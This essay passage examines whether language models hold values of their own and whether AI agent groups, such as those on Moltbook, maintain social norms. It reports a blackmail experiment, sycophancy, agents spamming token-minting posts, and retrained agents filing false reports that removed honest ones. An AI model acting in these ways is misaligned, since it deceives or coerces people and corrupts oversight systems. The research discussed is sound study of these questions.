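Similar tests can work on agents that do not talk. The observers of the unknown colony could check whether a finder calls just as often when the food is in a different place, and whether it stops calling once it learns that the food is poisonous. If it kept calling the others to food it knew was poisonous, it would probably be calling automatically, or at least not for their benefit.

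It is also hard to tell whether a language model has stable values because it can adopt many characters. When asked, it can write a strict defence of keeping promises and then an equally fluent defence of breaking them. Freire and colleagues discuss the suggestion that all of a model's dialogue is a kind of role-play. An actor who plays a murderer still has values of his own, but it is not obvious what a model's own values would be apart from its roles.

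The best candidate for having stable values is the character that a model plays by default, which its developer has trained it to keep up. That character would have to persist through changes of user, task and incentive. Libert and colleagues cite an experiment in which a system could resort to blackmail. Calling the system "the AI system" in the text instead of giving it a name changed its behaviour more than removing the explicit conflict between its goals did. At least in that experiment, the default character did not reliably determine what the system did.

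### Values from training, upbringing and selection

Even if a model's values were stable, someone could argue that they belonged to the company that trained it. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes how training on human feedback makes a model more likely to give answers that people consider desirable. It also notes a side effect, sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear rather than the truth. If a model's moral opinions changed to suit each user, it would be strange to call any of them the model's own.

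An AI system's firm opinions may still come from outside it. *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public texts, finds that the company's judgements shape Claude early, through the company's choice of principles, prompts, labels and thresholds. Under these texts, Claude may disagree openly and refuse harmful requests, but some other disagreement counts as misalignment. Anthropic therefore decides which of Claude's objections show good judgement and which are faults to remove through training.

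One reply is that people don't choose the source of their values either. Parents decide which of a child's objections to listen to and which to punish, and the child starts with no values by which to judge those decisions. Parental love evolved because it helped spread the parents' genes, but a mother's love is still her own, and it is still for her child. Similarly, a company might train a model to be honest in order to sell more subscriptions, but the value the model acquired, if any, would be honesty rather than sales.

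Philosophers disagree about whether a value's history affects whether it is a person's own. Harry Frankfurt held that a desire is a person's own if the person identifies with it, regardless of how it arose. Alfred Mele objected in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) with the case of Beth, an easy-going philosopher whose dean wants her to work as hard as her colleague Ann. Brainwashers secretly give Beth Ann's values. Beth now endorses a life of constant work, but Mele denies that these values are her own in the way Ann's are, because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's ability to control her mental life.

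A model's first training is closer to early upbringing than to Beth's case, because the untrained network has no values to override, though training is far more deliberate than upbringing. Retraining a finished model is more like Beth's case, especially if the model had objected to the change. But the comparison works only if the model had stable values beforehand, and the tests leave that in doubt.

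People can also revise the values they were brought up with. An adult can reject her parents' religion and live differently from then on. A model can criticise its training in a conversation, but its next conversation normally starts with the same *weights*, the numbers set by training. A system with lasting memory could keep the criticism and act on it, although its developer could usually undo the change. The capacity to revise one's values is part of Rawls's second moral power, so this is a real difference between today's models and most adults. Models differ less in this respect from young children, whose values we still describe as theirs.

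Much of the disagreement comes from two senses of "own". How a system acquired its values probably matters to whether it deserves credit for them. The hypnotised Rowlands deserves no credit for mopping the floor, but the desire to mop it is still his motive. A value's origin matters much less for describing a morality. The Urapmin adopted Christianity from outside, and an anthropologist would still include it in an account of their morality. Similarly, Claude Sonnet's insistence on openness could count as its own value even though it came from training, as long as Claude Sonnet keeps to it in situations very different from the one Libert and colleagues tested.

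## Whether groups of AI agents maintain norms

An AI system whose verdicts change with the wording of a question might still behave consistently in a group if other members' reactions discouraged it from deviating, which would be social maintenance. But artificial agents can also cooperate, or settle on a common practice, without social maintenance.

### Robots that share food

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, simulated groups of eight small robots that pushed food items to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep a reward of *c* or give it up, in which case the other seven split a benefit of *b* equally. Each robot's behaviour depended on the 33 connection strengths in a very simple neural network, which were random at first. Robots with higher scores were more likely to pass their connection strengths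 on to the next generation, with some mutation and mixing.

The researchers ran 200 groups at a time for 500 generations, and set the relatedness *r* within each group by including more or fewer copies of the same robot. Sharing evolved when *r* was greater than *c*/*b*, as Hamilton's rule predicts. For instance, sharing became common when *r* was 0.75 and *c*/*b* was 0.25, and rare when these values were swapped. When *r* and *c*/*b* were equal, the robots shared about half of the food, as they had at the start.

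The robots could not sense whether another robot had shared, and their networks could not store past encounters, so they could not treat sharers better than the rest. Selfish robots became rare in closely related groups because the program that bred the next generation passed on fewer of their numbers. Sharing therefore persisted for hundreds of generations, but the robots did nothing to maintain it, so they were cooperating without a norm, like the yeast that excretes an enzyme.

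### Populations that agree on a letter

Language models can respond to what others have done, as long as their prompt includes a record of it. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had models play a naming game in populations of 24 agents. In each game, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt contained a record of its last five games and an instruction to maximise its own points, but no mention of a wider population.

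Every population, including those of up to 200 agents, settled on a single letter. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, an agent running on Llama 3.1 kept its letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. Populations of these agents usually settled on M, which testing one agent by itself would not have revealed. An agent had no preference between the letters on its first turn, but favoured M after a mixed record of successes and failures.

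Once a population had agreed on a letter, it kept it indefinitely. Each agent remembered only five games, so soon none had a record of how the convention began. Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% figure comes from populations of 48, where one such agent was enough. Llama 3.1 populations that started out agreeing on the weaker letter abandoned it without any added agents.

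An agent that deviates loses points, which gives it a reason to conform. But the experimenters' scoring system imposes this penalty, and it penalizes the partner that conformed equally. The partner cannot refuse to play with the deviant or do anything else to it. The agents keep to a letter because matching earns points, much as drivers keep to one side of the road. This is good evidence that language models can form and keep a convention, but the agents had almost no way to maintain one by responding to breaches.

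### Complaints on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, gave agents more ways to respond to one another. It works like the discussion site Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in communities on particular topics, and people are only supposed to watch. A person typically sets up an agent with OpenClaw, open-source software that runs a language model as a continuous assistant. The agent then regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook and follows its steps, such as reading new posts and perhaps commenting.

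Two early studies reported that agents objected to one another's conduct. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They classed a post as "action-inducing" if it contained words such as "run", "must" or "how to", and 18.4% of the posts did. Comments on these posts were more likely than those on other posts to contain warnings, which Manik and Wang also identified by keywords, such as "unsafe" and "risky".

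This is weak evidence of a norm because it relies on keywords. Comments on a post about running a program are more likely to contain the word "risky" than comments on a poem, and a comment can contain it while saying that the program isn't risky. A real warning may also be advice rather than criticism. Someone can warn hikers off an unsafe bridge without thinking that whoever recommended it did wrong.

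Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, studied a clearer offence. Agents had begun to flood Moltbook with posts that "minted" digital tokens under mbc-20, a system for trading tokens on the site. These posts, which contained a line of code, made up 57% of the more than a million posts in the researchers' data, and 96% of those made on 9 February. Of 160 communities that had nothing to do with cryptocurrency, 47 received minting posts, and Feng and colleagues call these "invaded".

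Feng and colleagues then looked for posts that discussed the minting in ordinary language. Of the 30 invaded communities with such posts, 21 produced at least one complaint. Sixty communities that had not been invaded also discussed the minting, and 30 of them complained. They describe this as enforcement across community boundaries.

Including communities that never mentioned the minting, 21 of 47 invaded communities complained (45%), compared with 30 of 113 others (27%). Invasion seems to make complaints more likely, but many invaded communities did not complain. The complaints from other communities may not have come from disinterested bystanders. One agent wrote that "my feed is 90% JSON blobs" (JSON is the format of the minting code). An agent's feed can fill with minting posts even if nobody has minted anything in its own community, so it may be protesting as a victim.

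### Few replies and hardly any downvotes

In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in April. They collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook over 40 days and found "no evidence of agents enforcing community norms". They compared Moltbook with figures from earlier research on human platforms.

| Measure | Moltbook | Human platforms |
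|---|---|---|
| Pairs that respond to each other in both directions | 3.3% | 30–60% in online communities |
| Authors who comment under their own posts | 8.6% | About 30–40% on Reddit |
| Downvotes as a share of votes on posts | 0.6% | Typically 10–20% on Reddit |
| Users who stop taking part | 92.7% within 40 days | 40–50% of new users within a week on Reddit |

The last row is only a rough comparison, because Zerhoudi and colleagues counted an agent as gone if it had been silent for the final two days, and some of those agents may have come back. The downvotes matter most here, since they are the closest thing Moltbook has to a penalty that any member can impose. The 6.7 million comments received only 1,084 downvotes. The ten authors who produced the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes, so if anything, other agents were rewarding them.

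Both teams can be right about what they measured. Feng and colleagues found 305 distinct complaints about minting, about three for every 10,000 posts in their data. An analysis of votes and reply patterns would easily miss so few. If an objection counts as enforcement, "no evidence" of enforcement is therefore too strong. But Feng and colleagues' claim that agents "actively enforce" norms is also too strong, because a complaint posted in one community may never reach an agent minting in another. A minting agent on Moltbook lost almost nothing, unlike a silent eater in the unknown colony, which loses its meal.

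The teams also disagree about whether the communities had customs to defend. Feng and colleagues found recurring types of post that a language model judged to be clear norms in 130 of 189 communities. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted posts into 13 topics and found nearly all of them mixed together in 92.5% of the communities they analysed. These findings are compatible, because a chess community could have a standard way for members to introduce themselves and still discuss many topics other than chess. But a recurring type of post is not enough to establish a norm, since hundreds of agents may produce it because they run on similar models and follow the same checklist.

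### Whether objections changed later behaviour

Neither of the studies that found objections tested whether the objections changed agents' behavior. Manik and Wang had no record of whether any agent carried out the risky instructions, with or without a warning. Feng and colleagues did not check whether agents minted less after others complained.

Complaints seem to have had little effect on the minting. On 14 February, Moltbook's instructions began to forbid cryptocurrency promotion in its largest community. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, cryptocurrency posts there fell from about 24,000 a day to about 4,200. Other posts became rarer too, so the share of cryptocurrency posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. It had fallen to 15% in the week before 25 February. On that date, the platform introduced a test for new posts and relaxed its rules about following other agents, and the share then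 rose to 53%. If complaining agents had been holding the minting down, it should not have recovered so easily.

More direct studies of feedback have produced conflicting results. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents did not adapt what they wrote in response to votes and comments, and did not become more alike by interacting. Feng and colleagues report that 71% of agents wrote posts less like their stated persona after their most popular post than before it. They attribute this to the reward, but they also found that agents generally drift from their personas over time, and they did not compare these agents with similar ones that never had a popular post.

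An objection may not influence an agent for long. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the agents as having no lasting memory between sessions, so an agent could agree with a complaint in one session and have no trace of it in the next. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports that behaviour depends mainly on a file called SOUL.md, which describes the agent's character, and hardly on social feedback. Some agents are allowed to edit this file, and a few have changed character as a result. If an agent rewrote its file after others objected and behaved differently from then on, that would be much better evidence that the group maintains norms than any number of complaints.

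### People, instructions and training text

People may have produced or directed some of the behaviour attributed to the agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) points out that anyone with an API key (a password for programs) could post under an agent's name. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. Manik and Wang nevertheless treat every post in their data as an agent's work. People could have written some of the complaints, and some people presumably told their agents to mint tokens.

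People can't be directing most of the activity post by post, since many accounts post faster than anyone could type. But people also direct agents through written instructions. Moltbook's instruction files recommended correcting posts that were wrong, so an agent that objected may just have been following them. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived versions of these files with what agents did next. When the rules limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments on their first day, the average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. General advice, such as to upvote good posts, had little effect when it was outside the checklist. After an instruction to upvote whatever they enjoyed was added to the checklist, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, although the researchers had just four days of data.

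A limit that the platform imposes is not social maintenance, because the platform is not a member of the community. The common checklist can make thousands of agents behave alike without any of them caring what the others do.

Shared training raises a similar problem, since it can work like an instinct. Language models have learned from text written by people, who often complain about spam on discussion sites. A model placed on a site that looks like Reddit may produce a complaint because that is what usually comes next in such text. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) describes agents as drifting from their assigned roles towards behaviour typical of their training data. Feng and colleagues' figures are consistent with this, but they show only that posts moved away from the persona, not what they moved towards.

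Researchers could test this explanation by showing a model a single minting post outside Moltbook and asking it to continue the page. If it complained as often as agents on Moltbook did, the community would have contributed nothing to the complaints. That would not rule out a norm, because human newcomers also bring habits of complaining from elsewhere. A complaint copied from Reddit would help maintain a norm on Moltbook if it made other agents stop minting.

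### Reporting and removal

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated three settings in which agents could penalize one another by filing reports. The agents marketed products, competed as chatbots or fished in a shared lake, and their prompts stated the norms, such as a ban on deceptive claims about products. In the simplest version, any report removed the reported agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

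Half of the agents in each group were "bad". The researchers prompted some of these to win aggressively or misuse reports, and retrained others on bad advice and insecure code without giving them such prompts. The retrained agents broke the norms more often than agents trained on good examples, although both had the same instructions to follow the norms. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the retrained agents also filed many false reports against competitors. The system then removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

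In the fishing setting, the retrained agents' reports were mostly accurate, while the aggressively prompted agents made false reports that removed most of the fishing population within three rounds. An agent that takes too many fish leaves fewer for everyone, so even an agent with no regard for the rules gains by reporting the overfishing. Male cleaner wrasses likewise gain by chasing females that bite clients. An accurate report is therefore poor evidence that an agent accepts the norm.

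Ye and Steinhardt then tried to make the system harder to abuse. A small language model checked reports before anyone lost its place, and each agent acquired a reputation for reporting accurately. After *v* accurate and *f* false reports, its reputation was

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

An agent could protect its reputation by mixing true reports with false ones. The researchers therefore penalized each false report more heavily than the last, replacing *f* with *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*), where *k* sets the severity of the penalty. A new agent starts with a reputation of 0.67. After four accurate and four false reports, its reputation is 0.55 under the first formula, but only 0.16 under the second if *k* is 3. Reports from agents with low reputations counted for less, and eventually for almost nothing.

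This version was the best or second best of the five systems in 11 of 12 tests. Ye and Steinhardt scored how well each system removed violators while sparing the rest. A score of 1 is no better than chance. Against the retrained marketing agents, the escalating penalty scored 2.76 and the simplest system scored 1.33.

These results show that reports can change who remains in a group. They are weaker evidence on whether the threat of removal changes how agents behave, because the main measure counts which agents the system removed. The good agents may have followed the norms only because their prompts told them to, whether or not anyone could report them. One could test this by running the same populations with and without reporting and comparing how often the remaining agents break the norms. If reporting made no difference to that rate, removal would be affecting the group by changing who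 is in it, much as selection did with the robots.

### How to recognise a lasting norm

Researchers could look for a norm by starting two copies of a network like Moltbook, with the same models and instructions. In one copy, a few planted agents would follow a custom that the instructions don't mention. For example, after asking for advice, they would report whether it had worked, and they would object when others didn't do the same. If ordinary agents took up the custom in that copy but not in the other, neither their training nor their instructions could explain it by itself. The researchers would also have to keep people from posting.

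The next step would be to hide the objections from a random half of the agents that failed to report back. If agents that saw an objection were more likely to report back the next time, the objections would be helping to maintain the custom. But language models tend to follow whatever instructions they read, so some of the planted agents should make an equally firm demand for something that isn't customary, such as ending every post with a colour. An agent that met both demands equally often would be obeying whoever had written to it last. If agents ignored the demand about colours or objected to it, that would be stronger evidence that they were maintaining a norm.

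Members would also have to maintain the custom themselves. After it had spread, the researchers would remove the planted agents and check whether the others kept objecting to breaches, including those that did not harm them. They would then replace the remaining members a few at a time, eventually with agents running on a different company's model. If newcomers still learned to report back, the custom would no longer depend on any particular agent or on the tendencies of one model.

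Finally, the researchers could put agents at a disadvantage for following the custom, perhaps by limiting each agent to a few posts a day, so that reporting back used up a post that might have earned upvotes. Ashery and colleagues' agents always gained by matching their partners, so nobody knows whether they would have kept their letter if doing so had put them at a disadvantage. If most agents on the new network went on reporting back, but did so less often when the researchers hid all objections, the group would be maintaining a norm that had survived changes of members, model and incentives. None of the published studies described here has met all of these conditions.
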